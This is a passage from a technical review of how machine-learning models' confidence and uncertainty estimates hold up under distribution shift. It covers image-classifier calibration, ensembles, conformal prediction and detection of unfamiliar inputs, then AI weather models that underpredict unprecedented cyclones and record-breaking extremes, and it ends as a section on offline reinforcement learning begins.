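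Ovadia and colleagues also tested methods on inputs for which no available answer was correct, and most methods often gave confident predictions. A network trained to read handwritten digits, for instance, was confident about pictures of letters. The researchers also trained classifiers on DNA sequences from ten kinds of bacteria, then tested them on a mix that included sequences from 60 other kinds. Even for the best method, predictions with a stated confidence of at least 90% were right less than 65% of the time.

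### Newer architectures and larger training sets

The 2019 experiments used convolutional networks, which look for small local patterns and combine them layer by layer. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) measured the calibration of 180 image classifiers, including two newer kinds without convolutions, the Vision Transformer and the MLP-Mixer. Calibration still worsened with shift, but more slowly for these two kinds. Larger models were slightly worse calibrated on clean images but, in most families, better calibrated on heavily damaged ones.

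Minderer and colleagues suspected that architecture, rather than more training data, explained the difference. They compared versions of one convolutional network pretrained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million or 300 million images. After temperature scaling, the calibration errors on clean images were 1.85%, 1.82% and 1.85%. They also warned that the number of bins used to calculate calibration error can reverse the apparent relation between accuracy and calibration, because small bins add an upward bias that depends on accuracy. Their comparison between families also held under the Brier score, which doesn't use bins.

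*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three older classifiers with three more recent ones, ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA, which were trained on much larger image collections with newer methods. The recent models were underconfident on familiar images, in this case clean ImageNet photographs. ConvNeXt had an accuracy of 86.2% and a calibration error of 9.4%, while an older Vision Transformer had 81.8% and 3.8%.

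The recent models' calibration error fell as the images became more damaged. These models started out underconfident, and their accuracy fell faster than their confidence, as in older models, which brought the two closer together. On ImageNet-V2, a new set of photographs collected in the same way as the original, calibration error fell by 2.2 to 3.7 percentage points for the recent models and rose by 1.6 to 5.1 points for the older ones.

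Temperature scaling on clean images removes the underconfidence that had offset the overconfidence caused by damage. Suppose a two-class model has an average confidence of 78% and an accuracy of 86% on clean images, and both are 60% on badly damaged images. A temperature of 0.7 raises confidence on clean images to the correct 86%, but it also raises confidence on damaged images to 64%, which is above the model's accuracy. Temperature scaling had a similar effect on EVA, increasing its calibration error by 1.8 points at the fourth level of damage and by 3.4 at the fifth.

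The improvement did not carry over to medicine. Hekler and colleagues adapted several models to about 10,000 photographs of skin lesions and then damaged the test images. Calibration error rose along with the error rate in every model, including ConvNeXt and BEiT. They conclude that the robustness on ImageNet came from how the models were trained, particularly on vast numbers of similar images. This is plausible, but they did not vary one training factor at a time, and Minderer and colleagues, who did vary the amount of data, found no effect on clean images. Damaged ImageNet photographs may also be more familiar to a model trained on a very large collection, which probably contains many blurred and badly lit pictures.

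Artificially damaged images may be a poor guide to the shifts that occur in practice. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models on eight tasks with real shifts, such as a change of mammography scanner or wildlife cameras in new places. Models adapted from large pretrained ones (foundation models) were consistently better calibrated than those trained from scratch, both before and after the shift. This is consistent with the skin-lesion result, because a model can start out better calibrated and still get worse. Improving calibration on shifted images often made it worse on familiar ones.

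Measurements from 2026 still show large errors under shift. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested foundation models for satellite images and found that temperature scaling reduced calibration error under light artificial cloud but had begun to increase it by the fourth of five cloud levels. Temperature scaling still improved the probability given to the correct labels at the fifth level, so whether it helps depends on the score used. *TrustMix* (2026) presents a correction fitted only to clean images. At the highest level of image damage, this correction had the lowest calibration error, or tied for it, on three image collections. Its results on the probability of the correct labels were less consistent, and the evidence so far comes from the method's inventors.

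CLIP, a model that learned to match pictures with captions, can classify images from the names of the classes alone. It is fairly well calibrated on many tasks without further training. *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that its calibration error averaged 4.4% across ten image collections, ranging from 1.6% for common objects to 9.1% for satellite images. In *Shift-Aware Calibration for Fine-Tuned CLIP*, Lv, Chen and colleagues (2025) report that adapting CLIP to a task can damage this calibration, particularly for classes missing from the adaptation data. They correct each prediction according to how far the adapted model's scores have moved from the original's. Other methods adapt CLIP to new images as they arrive, without labels. In *Respect Your Zero-Shot Uncertainty* (2026), spreading the adapted model's probabilities out again, about as widely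 as in the original CLIP, gave the lowest average calibration error for every adaptation method tested.

### Ensembles and Bayesian averaging

An ensemble that averages its members' probabilities is less confident than they are only where they disagree. Suppose each of five networks assigns 95% probability to one of two classes. If all five predict the same class, the ensemble's confidence is also 95%. If three predict one class and two predict the other, its confidence is 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 5% = 59%.

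Ovadia and colleagues tested whether ensembles did well only because ten networks have more capacity than one. Doubling a single network's filters, the units that detect local patterns, did not improve its calibration on moderately or heavily damaged images, so the benefit seems to come from averaging different solutions. An ensemble of five networks provided most of the gain.

An ensemble's members can also agree on a wrong answer, as the hundred straight lines fitted to the van's records did. More flexible networks can share a bias too. If five networks' estimates of the risk on the flooded road all drift to 1%, the frequency of harm in their training data, the ensemble's estimate is also 1%.

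Earlier studies disagreed about whether ensembles are better calibrated than their members. One reason is that averaging lowers confidence on both familiar and shifted images. This helps on shifted images, where members are usually overconfident, but if each member is already calibrated on familiar images, the average tends to be underconfident there. Roschewitz and colleagues found that ensembles improved calibration on both familiar and shifted images. Under shift, calibrating each member before averaging worked better than calibrating the average.

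Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues showed in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (2021) that Bayesian averaging can do worse on damaged images than a single ordinary network, even when it is computed very accurately. Bayesian averaging combines the predictions of many possible settings of one network in proportion to their posterior probability, so it should cover more of the solutions that fit the data. The problem comes from weights that the training data leave undetermined. In pictures of handwritten digits, the corner pixels are always black, with a value of zero, so the weights attached to them don't affect the network's predictions on the training images. The posterior for those weights is therefore identical to the prior.

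Ordinary training usually includes a penalty on large weights, which pushes these useless weights to zero. Bayesian averaging instead draws them at random from the prior. This has no effect until an image arrives with static in its corners. Suppose 100 corner pixels take the value 0.5 and the prior gives each weight a standard deviation of 0.1. Each draw then adds a random amount to the unit's input, with a standard deviation of

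0.5 × 0.1 × √100 = 0.5

Averaging over many draws does not cancel this noise, because a ReLU unit passes positive values and blocks negative ones. The same happens with any combination of pixels that is constant across the training images.

Izmailov and colleagues propose a prior that keeps weights small along directions in which the training images hardly vary. They also explain that many cruder approximations to Bayesian averaging avoid the problem because they start from an ordinarily trained network, whose useless weights are already near zero. The random weights do represent real ignorance about what corner pixels mean, but the standard prior does not include the guess a person would make, that static in the corners is irrelevant to the digit.

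### A second model that predicts the error

Disagreement between members cannot reveal an error that they all make. Lahlou, Jain and colleagues proposed a more direct approach in their 2021 paper *DEUP*, short for direct epistemic uncertainty prediction. They train a second model to predict the first one's loss on examples that the first did not train on. Subtracting an estimate of the loss that comes from chance alone leaves the part that a better model could avoid:

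epistemic uncertainty = predicted loss − irreducible loss

This definition counts misspecification as a source of uncertainty. At x = 0.5, in the middle of the van's records, the best straight line is too high by 0.083. A hundred lines would agree closely there, but their squared errors on held-out records would exceed the noise by an average of 0.083² = 0.007. A second model could learn this excess.

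The second model also has to extrapolate outside the data. The line's squared error is 0.028 at x = 1 and 38 at x = 3. If the second model is a network whose output levels off where the data end, it will predict about 0.028 for the fast collision at x = 3 too. A fourth-degree polynomial would correctly predict 38, but only because the squared difference between the line and x² happens to be a fourth-degree polynomial.

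Lahlou and colleagues reduce this difficulty by giving the second model inputs besides x, including an estimate of how common similar examples were in training. The second model can then learn that errors tend to be larger where data are sparse, and apply this to regions outside the training data. Their approach suits systems that keep collecting data, because these can measure the first model's error on each new example before training on it. Without such measurements, we can only guess how rarity relates to error outside the training data.

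### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction returns a set of answers instead of one and guarantees how often the set contains the truth. It works with any model, even a misspecified one. A developer who wants 90% coverage first runs the classifier on, say, 99 labelled images it did not train on. Each image gets a score, which is 1 minus the probability the classifier gave to the correct class, so a high score means a bad prediction. The developer uses the 90th smallest score as a cutoff. For a new image, the set contains every class whose score would be at or below the cutoff.

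The guarantee is

P(the set contains the correct answer) ≥ 1 − α

where α is the accepted failure rate, here 10%. It rests on exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the 99 old examples and the new one is equally probable. The new image's score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 (leaving ties aside), so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable.

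*Conformalized Decision Risk Assessment* (Zhou, Orfanoudaki and Zhu, 2025) applies the same idea to actions, estimating how likely it is that a decision a person has already chosen, such as a treatment plan, will turn out not to be the best one. The method simulates an outcome and draws a region around it, sized using past prediction errors. It then finds the highest coverage at which the chosen decision is still the best everywhere in the region. If that coverage is 85%, the estimated risk is at most 15%. The guarantee holds on average over cases and again assumes exchangeability.

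Shift breaks this assumption. Coverage on the new distribution is at least 1 − α − d, where d is the total variation distance between the old and new distributions, the largest difference in the probability they assign to any event. With α = 0.1 and d = 0.3, the guarantee drops from 90% to 60%. If the two distributions do not overlap, d is 1 and there is no guarantee. For the van, a 95% conformal interval based on the sizes of the line's past errors has the same width at every speed, so at x = 3 it misses the true average harm by almost as much as the line does.

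Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues showed in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) that weighting restores the guarantee if the relation between inputs and outcomes has not changed and the density ratio p\*(x)/p(x) is known. Their method also produces a larger prediction set when there are too few similar examples. For example, half the patients in the hospital's new ward are severe cases, but the developer might have only 400 labelled records from the old wards, four of them severe. Each severe record would then have a weight of about 50, and all 400 records together would have a weight of 400. A new severe patient would also have a weight of 50, which is 11% of the new total of 450. The method allows for the possibility that the new patient's own score is the worst, and because 11% exceeds the accepted 10%, the set must include both death and survival. That set is useless as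 a prediction, but it does warn the doctor. The warning depends on knowing the density ratio, and if the hospital believed that the new ward was like the old ones, it would get a confident answer instead.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

A detector of unfamiliar inputs and a predictor of errors can flag very different inputs. Suppose a classifier sees 1,000 photographs of snow-covered road signs, unlike any in its training data, and reads 800 of them correctly. It also misreads 400 of 10,000 ordinary photographs. A perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would flag all 1,000 snowy signs, including the 800 the classifier read correctly, and miss the 400 errors on ordinary photographs. A perfect predictor of errors would flag 600 photographs, 200 snowy and 400 ordinary.

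Li and colleagues object to detecting unfamiliar images from a classifier's confidence or internal features, because a classifier learns only features that help with its task. For example, an aeroplane may happen to have the features that a classifier learned for telling cats from dogs and that are typical of cats. The classifier will then be confident, even though the aeroplane looks nothing like either animal. They argue that larger models, ensembles and training on examples of unfamiliar images do not remove this problem. They also find limitations in models that estimate how probable an image is, although these seem to measure unfamiliarity directly.

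In their 2022 paper *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues asked whether any algorithm can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs from familiar examples alone. Given enough data, the algorithm must come close to the best detector in its model family, whatever the unfamiliar inputs turn out to be. They prove that this is impossible when familiar and unfamiliar inputs can overlap. For example, two clinics might use the same training scans, 1% of which are grainy. In the first clinic, the unfamiliar inputs come from a broken scanner and are nearly all grainy, so the best detector rejects grainy scans. In the second, they are clear scans of animals, so the best detector accepts grainy ones. Because the training scans are the same, an algorithm cannot learn from them which rule is better.

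Fang and colleagues also prove that detection is learnable under some restrictions, for example when there are finitely many possible inputs, the familiar and unfamiliar ones do not overlap, and the model family is rich enough. They argue that the conditions for impossibility may not hold in some practical settings. In 2017, Hendrycks and Gimpel found in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* that correct predictions tend to have higher confidence than both wrong predictions and predictions on unfamiliar inputs. Low confidence is therefore an imperfect sign of both errors and unfamiliar inputs. Hendrycks and others later trained detectors on a varied set of unrelated images, and the detectors also recognised kinds of unfamiliar image that were not in that set.

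Roschewitz and colleagues added a small number of texture photographs, which were unrelated to the task and belonged to none of the classes, to the images used for calibration. For single models, this was the most effective way to improve calibration under real shifts. For ensembles, it worsened the trade-off between calibration on familiar and shifted images. Methods that lower confidence according to an image's distance from the training data did not necessarily do better than simpler ones.

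When people use a model's confidence to decide which predictions to check by hand, it matters more that wrong answers get lower confidence than right ones than that confidence matches accuracy. Minderer and colleagues compared pairs of models in which one was more accurate and the other better calibrated, and let each model refer its least confident cases to a person for a fixed penalty. The more accurate model had the lower total penalty unless it referred more than 70% of cases. That comparison used familiar images, and the satellite models in *Beyond Accuracy* suggest that the result may not hold under shift. On clean images, the more accurate models were generally also better at giving their wrong answers lower confidence, with a rank correlation of 0.73. Under artificial cloud and sensor noise, the correlation fell to as low as −0.53, so someone who chose the most accurate model could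 get one whose confidence was a worse guide to which answers to check.

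## Weather models and storms stronger than any they have seen

Researchers can make a photograph less familiar by blurring it, but they can't make a real hurricane stronger. They can, however, delete the strong hurricanes from a weather model's training data and then test the model on them. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) did this with a model called FourCastNet. (A gray swan is an event that is physically possible but missing from the historical record.)

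Weather services have long made forecasts by solving equations for the movement of air, heat and moisture. An AI weather model instead learns from past weather how the atmosphere changes over a few hours, and makes longer forecasts by using its own output as the next input. FourCastNet uses 20 atmospheric variables and moves forward six hours at a time. Like most such models, it learns from ERA5, a reconstruction of past global weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. On standard measures of accuracy, AI models now match or beat the best physics-based ones, and they need far less computing power to run. But those measures average over mostly ordinary weather, so errors in forecasting the strongest storms have little effect on them.

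### Deleting the strong cyclones

The lower the air pressure at the centre of a tropical cyclone, the stronger the storm. Sun and colleagues took the ERA5 data for 1979 to 2015 and removed every snapshot in which the pressure anywhere in the tropics was below 988 hectopascals (hPa). This deleted a quarter of the data, including roughly all the hurricanes and typhoons of Category 3 and above on the usual scale of 1 to 5. In all, the experiment used five datasets:

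| Training data | What is missing |
|---|---|
| Full | Nothing |
| No strong cyclones | Every snapshot with tropical pressure below 988 hPa |
| Random removal | The same number of snapshots, none with a strong cyclone |
| No strong Pacific cyclones | Snapshots below 988 hPa in the tropical Western Pacific |
| No strong Atlantic cyclones | Snapshots below 988 hPa in the tropical North Atlantic |

A model trained without strong cyclones might fail simply because it had less data to learn from. To check for this, the researchers made a control dataset by removing other data at random. It is just as small and has the same mix of seasons, but it keeps every strong cyclone. To account for chance in training, they trained five models on each dataset from different random starting weights, 25 in all.

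The models were tested on 20 storms from 2018 to 2023, classed in the study as Category 5 because their central pressure in ERA5 stayed below 970 hPa for at least 12 hours. Each model forecast each storm from 51 slightly different estimates of the weather on the starting day, so the five models for each dataset produced 255 forecasts per storm.

In 2023, the winds of Hurricane Lee, one of the 20, rose by 140 km/h in a day. The models trained on the full data and those trained with random removal predicted this fairly well, though about a day late, and almost all their forecasts had the pressure falling below 970 hPa. Every forecast from the models trained without strong cyclones had Lee weakening at first and then slowly recovering, with the pressure above 980 hPa for all five days. Anyone relying on these forecasts would have prepared for a moderate Category 3 storm.

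The other storms gave similar results. When a forecast began a day before the real storm reached 988 hPa, the models trained without strong cyclones had some skill for the first day. As the real storm passed 988 hPa, the predicted strengthening slowed sharply, and the predicted pressure barely fell below 980 hPa. When a forecast began a day after the storm had passed 988 hPa, with starting conditions already outside the training data, these models predicted that the storm would weaken. These results resemble the drift towards a constant in image networks, except that the forecasts of growing storms stalled just beyond the edge of the training range instead of returning to its average.

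The models trained with data removed at random did about as well as those trained on the full data, so the size of the dataset was not the problem.

### No warning in the spread or the scores

Forecasters often judge uncertainty by how much a set of forecasts disagrees. The 255 forecasts of Hurricane Lee varied both the starting weather and the model's weights, but when the models were trained without strong cyclones, every forecast missed the storm's strength. Across all 20 storms, none of these models' forecasts reached the lowest pressure observed. A few reached 970 hPa, but only because the simulation had become unstable and was about to break down. Sun and colleagues conclude that the forecasts contained no sign of the error, and they call such false negatives the worst type of error for high-stakes decisions.

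A weather service could not have told from standard test scores alone which models had been trained without strong cyclones. Those models matched the ones trained on the full data on global weather, tropical weather and storms of Category 1 and 2. They also predicted the paths of the Category 5 storms about as well. A cyclone's path depends mainly on the large-scale winds around it, which are not rare.

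The training data still contained pressures below 988 hPa, because the researchers had removed them only from the tropics and many deep storms from the middle latitudes remained. Those storms get their energy from the contrast between warm and cold air, whereas tropical cyclones get theirs from the heat released when water vapour condenses. In the tropics, wind speed rises markedly as pressure falls below 1,000 hPa, but in the middle latitudes the relation is much looser. The training data therefore lacked the combination of such low pressure with the winds, heat and moisture of a tropical cyclone. A check that only compared pressure with the lowest value anywhere in the training data would not have given a warning.

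### Learning from another ocean

The models whose training data lacked strong cyclones in only one ocean did much better. They predicted strengthening for every test storm in that ocean, from both starting points, and for many storms the predicted pressure fell well below 970 hPa. For three of the 13 Western Pacific storms, the models trained without strong Pacific cyclones did about as well as those trained on the full data.

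Sun and colleagues found this encouraging and somewhat surprising, because FourCastNet's inputs contain indirect information about location, so the network could have learned a separate rule for each ocean. They suggest the remaining shortfall came from training on fewer strong storms. This explanation fits the Pacific, which accounted for about 51% of the snapshots removed to create the dataset without strong cyclones. It is less convincing for the Atlantic, which accounted for only 9%, because models trained without strong Atlantic cyclones were still trained on nearly all the strong cyclones in the world. Some of what FourCastNet learns about cyclones may be specific to one ocean.

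In 2024, the AI model GraphCast predicted Dubai's record rainfall well. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, by Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), cites this as a sign that models can predict a new event if it resembles past extremes in other regions. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, call this ability translocation and argue that it greatly enriches the training data. In effect, a model predicting the weather in one place can draw on forty years of data from every place with similar weather. Dubai is only one event, but together with the one-ocean results it suggests that a storm unprecedented in one place can still resemble storms in the training data of a global model.

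### A quarter of a million broken records

Zhang and colleagues used real forecasts to test whether AI models can always learn from similar weather elsewhere, in which case local records would pose no special difficulty. They divided the world's land, excluding Antarctica, into 244,450 grid cells. For each cell and calendar month, they found the highest temperature, lowest temperature and strongest wind between 1979 and 2017. They then collected every value in 2020 that broke one of these records, which gave 162,751 records for heat, 32,991 for cold and 53,345 for wind.

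The study compared three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, with HRES, the physics-based high-resolution forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. Over all of 2020, GraphCast and Fuxi, but not Pangu-Weather, predicted temperature better than HRES at most lead times (the time between making a forecast and the moment it describes). All three predicted wind better than HRES at nearly all lead times. But for record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES had smaller errors than every AI model at almost all lead times. Its advantage was largest for forecasts a few days ahead and shrank beyond five days.

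The AI models consistently predicted temperatures that were too low for heat records and too high for cold records, and winds that were too weak for wind records. They also predicted too few records. Their error grew almost linearly with the margin by which the weather broke the record, as if each forecast had a soft limit near the old record. With a hard limit, every extra degree of heat would add a degree of error. HRES also underestimated heat and wind records, but by much less, and its error on cold records hardly changed with the margin.

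The pattern also held in 2018 and across seasons and climate zones. Still, the number of independent events is far smaller than the number of records, because a single heatwave breaks records in many neighbouring cells. The GraphCast version used for 2020 had also trained on data up to 2019, so some of the 2020 records may not have exceeded everything in its training data. And a temperature that breaks the March record in a grid cell may be normal there in July, so many of these records are much closer to the training data than a Category 5 cyclone was for a model trained on nothing above Category 2.

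### The forecaster's dilemma

Judging forecasts only on the extremes that occurred can reward a bad forecaster. Suppose one person gives careful temperature forecasts for 100 days, and another copies them but adds 5 °C to each. If three of the days set heat records and the careful forecasts were 4 °C too low on each, the second person is off by only 1 °C on those days. On the other 97 days, the second person's forecasts are usually much worse. Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma, because a forecaster who knows that only extremes will count has a reason to predict them all the time.

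HRES might therefore have won by predicting too many extremes. Several checks make this unlikely:

- Its errors over the whole year were similar in size to those of the AI models. The number of records it predicted was also close to the number that occurred, apart from a slight excess of heat records at short lead times.
- Zhang and colleagues compared precision, the share of predicted records that occurred, with recall, the share of actual records that the model predicted. They shifted each model's forecasts up or down by various multiples of their standard deviation and recalculated both. Shifting GraphCast's forecasts upwards catches more heat records but also adds false alarms. At the same recall, HRES had higher precision, so a uniform correction would not close the gap.
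- They also selected cases by the forecast instead of the outcome, using only those where both HRES and an operational version of GraphCast predicted a record. HRES again had smaller errors, though this set was much smaller and left out the other AI models.

Selecting by outcome can also make a good forecast look too cautious. The AI models in this comparison aim at the average of the possible outcomes, and an average is usually too low on days when the outcome turns out to be exceptionally high. Suppose temperature follows a normal distribution, and measure it in standard deviations from its usual value. If the best forecast of the average has a correlation r with the outcome, then on days when the outcome is t above normal, the forecast falls short by

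(1 − r²) × t

on average. With r = 0.95, the shortfall is 0.29 at t = 3 and 0.39 at t = 4. A forecast that varies as much as real weather, as a physics-based simulation roughly does, falls short by (1 − r) × t at the same correlation, which is 0.15 and 0.20. In both cases the error grows in a straight line with t, although neither forecast has any difficulty with unfamiliar inputs.

The straight-line growth is therefore weaker evidence of failed extrapolation than Zhang and colleagues suggest. But this effect should be smallest at short lead times, when r is close to 1, and HRES had its largest advantage at those lead times. The experiment with deleted cyclones does not have this problem, because both versions of FourCastNet were tested on the same storms and differed only in their training data.

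Zhang and colleagues also compared which records each model predicted. The AI models' predictions were positively correlated, and the researchers infer that the models tend to err on the same events, perhaps because of biases in their shared training data. The evidence is indirect, since models that correctly predict the same records would also be correlated. If the inference is right, agreement between several AI models is little reason to trust their forecast of an unprecedented heatwave.

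### Better paths, weak winds

GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi each give a single forecast. Newer models produce many possible forecasts and learn to match the whole range of outcomes, which might help both with storms forecast as too weak and with missing warnings. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) compared three of these newer models with IFS-ENS, the European Centre's physics-based ensemble, on 178 tropical cyclones of at least hurricane strength. Each system made about 50 forecasts per storm.

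To score the predicted paths, they turned each set of forecasts into a map of probable positions and checked how much probability it gave to the storm's actual position. This table shows how often each AI model scored better than IFS-ENS:

| Model | 2021–2023 (106 storms) | 2025 (41 storms) |
|---|---|---|
| FourCastNet 3 | 58% | not tested |
| GenCast | 68% | 78% |
| FGN | not tested | about 90% |

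GenCast's 2025 figure is for an operational version with extra training. The score excludes forecasts in which the storm never forms or quickly disappears, but this does not explain FGN's lead. In 2025, tracking software found the right storm in 79% of FGN's forecasts and 66% of those from IFS-ENS. FGN also placed the areas of strongest wind and lowest pressure more accurately. But in TCBench, another benchmark that Chalumeau and colleagues cite, an American physics-based ensemble predicted paths better than the AI ensembles it was compared with.

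FGN and GenCast still predicted peak winds that were too weak, except at long lead times, when many storms had already faded. The physics-based IFS-ENS stayed within 10% of the reference winds on average. The AI ensembles were also too narrow. If 49 forecasts represent the uncertainty correctly, the actual wind should be stronger than all of them one time in 50, and weaker than all of them equally often. For FGN and GenCast, both happened too often at intermediate lead times, especially winds stronger than any forecast. IFS-ENS instead had too much spread at short and intermediate lead times in 2025.

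These results don't contradict the failures on deleted cyclones and broken records, because Chalumeau and colleagues chose storms for reaching hurricane strength, and ERA5 contains many hurricanes. The benchmark shows that AI models can predict the paths of rare storms very well, but it doesn't test the newer ensembles on storms stronger than any in their data. Zhang and colleagues expect these ensembles to have similar trouble, since they learn from the same history.

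### A generator set to produce extreme storms

StormGen, a diffusion model of rainfall in southeast Texas, produced storms beyond its training range. It turns random noise into a sequence of hourly rainfall maps in many small steps. Users give it the first hours of a real storm and describe the storm they want, such as how long it should last and how hard it may rain. In a 2026 preprint, *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records*, Tsao, Chaney and colleagues report a test in which they withheld from training the 96 storm periods with the most extreme combinations of duration and peak rainfall, including Hurricane Harvey of 2017.

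For each withheld storm, StormGen produced 32 sequences from the storm's early rainfall and a general setting for extreme storms. It received no information about how long or intense that storm had been. For a typical storm, 11 of the 32 sequences came within a factor of 1.25 of both the true duration and peak rainfall, and this share did not decline systematically for more severe storms.

The Harvey test used a single hour of rainfall to generate 64 sequences. They lasted between 32 and 96 hours, compared with 71 hours for Harvey in the reference data. Over two river catchments north of central Houston, the median sequence brought 268 mm of rain in the first 24 hours, about 60% more than the reference figure of 168 mm. One in ten brought more than about 460 mm. StormGen tends to produce storms that are too long and too wet, and Tsao and colleagues say its output needs calibration before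 anyone uses it to estimate how often such storms occur.

StormGen thus overestimated the risk, while FourCastNet underestimated it. FourCastNet had to predict from the weather alone whether a storm would become extreme, whereas the user had already specified this for StormGen. The test supports using a generator like StormGen to show what an extreme storm might look like, but not to predict whether one is coming.

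The evidence is also preliminary. The preprint's methods supplement does not describe the withheld-storm test, and a separate experiment on flood scenarios uses altered historical storms instead of StormGen's output.

### Why the forecasts are too weak

Missing data explain the difference between the versions of FourCastNet trained with and without strong cyclones. The two versions had the same design, training loss and resolution, and the random-removal control ruled out dataset size as the cause. But even with the full data, FourCastNet somewhat underestimated the strength of Category 5 storms. FGN and GenCast had plenty of hurricanes in their training data and still underestimated peak winds, so the underestimates must have other causes as well.

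One possible cause is the training loss. Suppose a storm is equally likely to hit either of two towns, with winds of 60 m/s in the town it hits and 20 m/s in the other. A forecast that picks one town is exactly right half the time and wrong by 40 m/s in both towns the other half, so its average squared error is 0.5 × 40² = 800. A forecast of 40 m/s for both towns is always wrong by 20 m/s, so its average squared error is 400. Training on squared error therefore favours the blurred forecast, although neither town will see winds of 40 m/s. McTaggart-Cowan, Magnusson and colleagues (2026) describe this as a double penalty in *WP-MIP*, a comparison of models from weather services around the world, because a misplaced storm counts as an error both where the model put it and where it really was.

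Smoothing probably contributes to the weak storms in single-forecast models, but it can't fully explain those in the newer ensembles. Chalumeau and colleagues measured how much of each forecast's variation lay in small-scale features, which smoothing would remove. GenCast had slightly less small-scale variation than ERA5 in the 2021–2023 tests. FGN had more than its reference data in 2025, yet its peak winds were still too weak. These measurements cover the whole globe, so they could miss some smoothing inside cyclones.

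The ERA5 training data also underestimate the peak winds of cyclones, so a model that reproduced ERA5 perfectly would still predict winds that are too weak. FGN and the operational GenCast were trained on ERA5 and then on the starting conditions of HRES forecasts, which contain stronger storms, but the winds and pressures they predicted stayed closer to those in ERA5. Chalumeau and colleagues suggest that the earlier training may still influence the models, but they did not test this directly. Weak storms in ERA5 cannot be the whole cause, because the GenCast version trained only on ERA5 predicted storms that were too weak even compared with ERA5. They also cannot explain the deleted-cyclone result, because Sun and colleagues both trained and tested their models on ERA5.

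Hassanzadeh and colleagues point to a different result of coarse data, which is that AI weather models largely lack the butterfly effect. In the real atmosphere, tiny differences in today's weather grow very quickly because errors spread from small, fast processes to larger ones. The researchers compared versions of Pangu-Weather that move forward by 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours at a time. With shorter steps, tiny differences grew faster and more realistically, but the period of useful forecasts fell from 9.3 days to 2.0 days.

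They also trained 12 networks with the same design and squared-error loss on a simple mathematical model of the atmosphere. Differences grew rapidly only in the networks whose training data included enough of the small, fast processes. The loss is therefore not the main reason that differences grow too slowly.

This might explain narrow ensembles, but only partly, because AI and physics-based forecasts diverge at similar rates when the initial differences are larger. Hassanzadeh and colleagues leave open whether the missing processes also cause the failures on unprecedented storms.

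Lack of physical constraints is another common explanation. Above the layer of air nearest the surface, the winds around a tropical cyclone approximately satisfy the gradient-wind balance:

g × ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + f × V

V is the speed of the wind around the centre, r is the distance from the centre, Z is the height of a surface of constant pressure, g is gravitational acceleration, and f measures the effect of the Earth's rotation. The inward pressure force on the left balances the outward centrifugal and Coriolis forces on the right.

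Category 5 storms in ERA5 satisfy this balance. Sun and colleagues found that FourCastNet's forecasts violate it within about 200 km of the centre, whether or not the training data included strong cyclones. The version trained on strong cyclones still predicted strengthening, so the violation can't be the main reason the other version failed. Chalumeau and colleagues found that FGN and GenCast linked strong winds to low pressure almost as closely as the reference data did, with rank correlations of −0.83 and −0.84 against −0.88, even though the predicted winds were too weak and the pressure was not low enough. The balance relates wind to pressure at one moment and does not determine whether a storm will strengthen, so adding it to the training loss may not help with storms stronger than any in the training data.

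Zhang and colleagues still think physics explains why HRES does better on record-breaking weather, and this is compatible with those findings. HRES steps the weather forward with equations that apply to storms of any strength, which is very different from adding one constraint to a model that otherwise learns from examples. But their comparison can't show that physics is the reason, because HRES differs from the AI models in many ways.

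### Adding storms that have not happened

Reweighting can't help when the training data contain no strong cyclones, so Sun and colleagues suggest adding artificial storms from physics-based models. They note that it is unclear how to place such storms in realistic global weather without causing unphysical forecasts.

Their other proposal uses an AI model to find extreme storms with less computing. Researchers would start many physics-based simulations, use quick AI forecasts to guess which ones are heading towards an extreme, and devote most of their computing time to those. The AI model could then train on the resulting storms. The forecasts would only need to identify promising simulations, not predict a storm's final strength accurately, but a model whose predictions level off near the edge of its training range might still do this poorly for the most extreme storms.

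Some weather services already combine AI and physics-based models while producing a forecast. McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues describe hybrids in which a physics-based model follows the large-scale pattern of an AI forecast and computes the local detail with its own equations. The large-scale winds then come from the AI model, which predicts them well, and peak intensity comes from the physics-based model.

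Zhang and colleagues recommend that weather services keep running physics-based and AI models in parallel. This provides a second forecast and could help warn forecasters when the AI forecasts may be too low. AI models trained on the same history can all underestimate the same storm, whereas a physics-based model doesn't depend on past examples of storms that strong. If it predicts a Category 5 hurricane and no AI forecast exceeds Category 3, forecasters have a reason to check whether the storm is outside the AI models' training data.

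## Choosing actions that are missing from the logged data

When a program picks the action with the highest estimated value, overestimating an action's value makes the program more likely to pick it. Errors that average zero over all the actions are therefore positive, on average, for the chosen one. If the estimates measure safety, the chosen action is usually riskier than estimated.

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, to choose actions that earn a high total reward. In *offline* reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed log of someone else's actions and can't try anything for itself. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) gives health records and recordings of human driving as examples of such logs. Learning from them avoids experimenting on patients or in traffic, which would be costly and dangerous. Each entry in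 the log lists a state (such as a van's position and speed), the action taken, the reward, and the next state. From these entries the agent learns a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each state. The log usually covers only some of the actions that are possible in a state, so the agent has to extrapolate to the rest.

### How choice gives errors a direction

Suppose the log contains thousands of examples of one action, which show that it is worth 0.5. Other actions never appear in the log, and each has a true value of 0. A model estimates their values with independent, normally distributed errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

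| Untried actions | Average of the highest estimate | Chance that it exceeds 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 31% |
| 3 | 0.85 | 67% |
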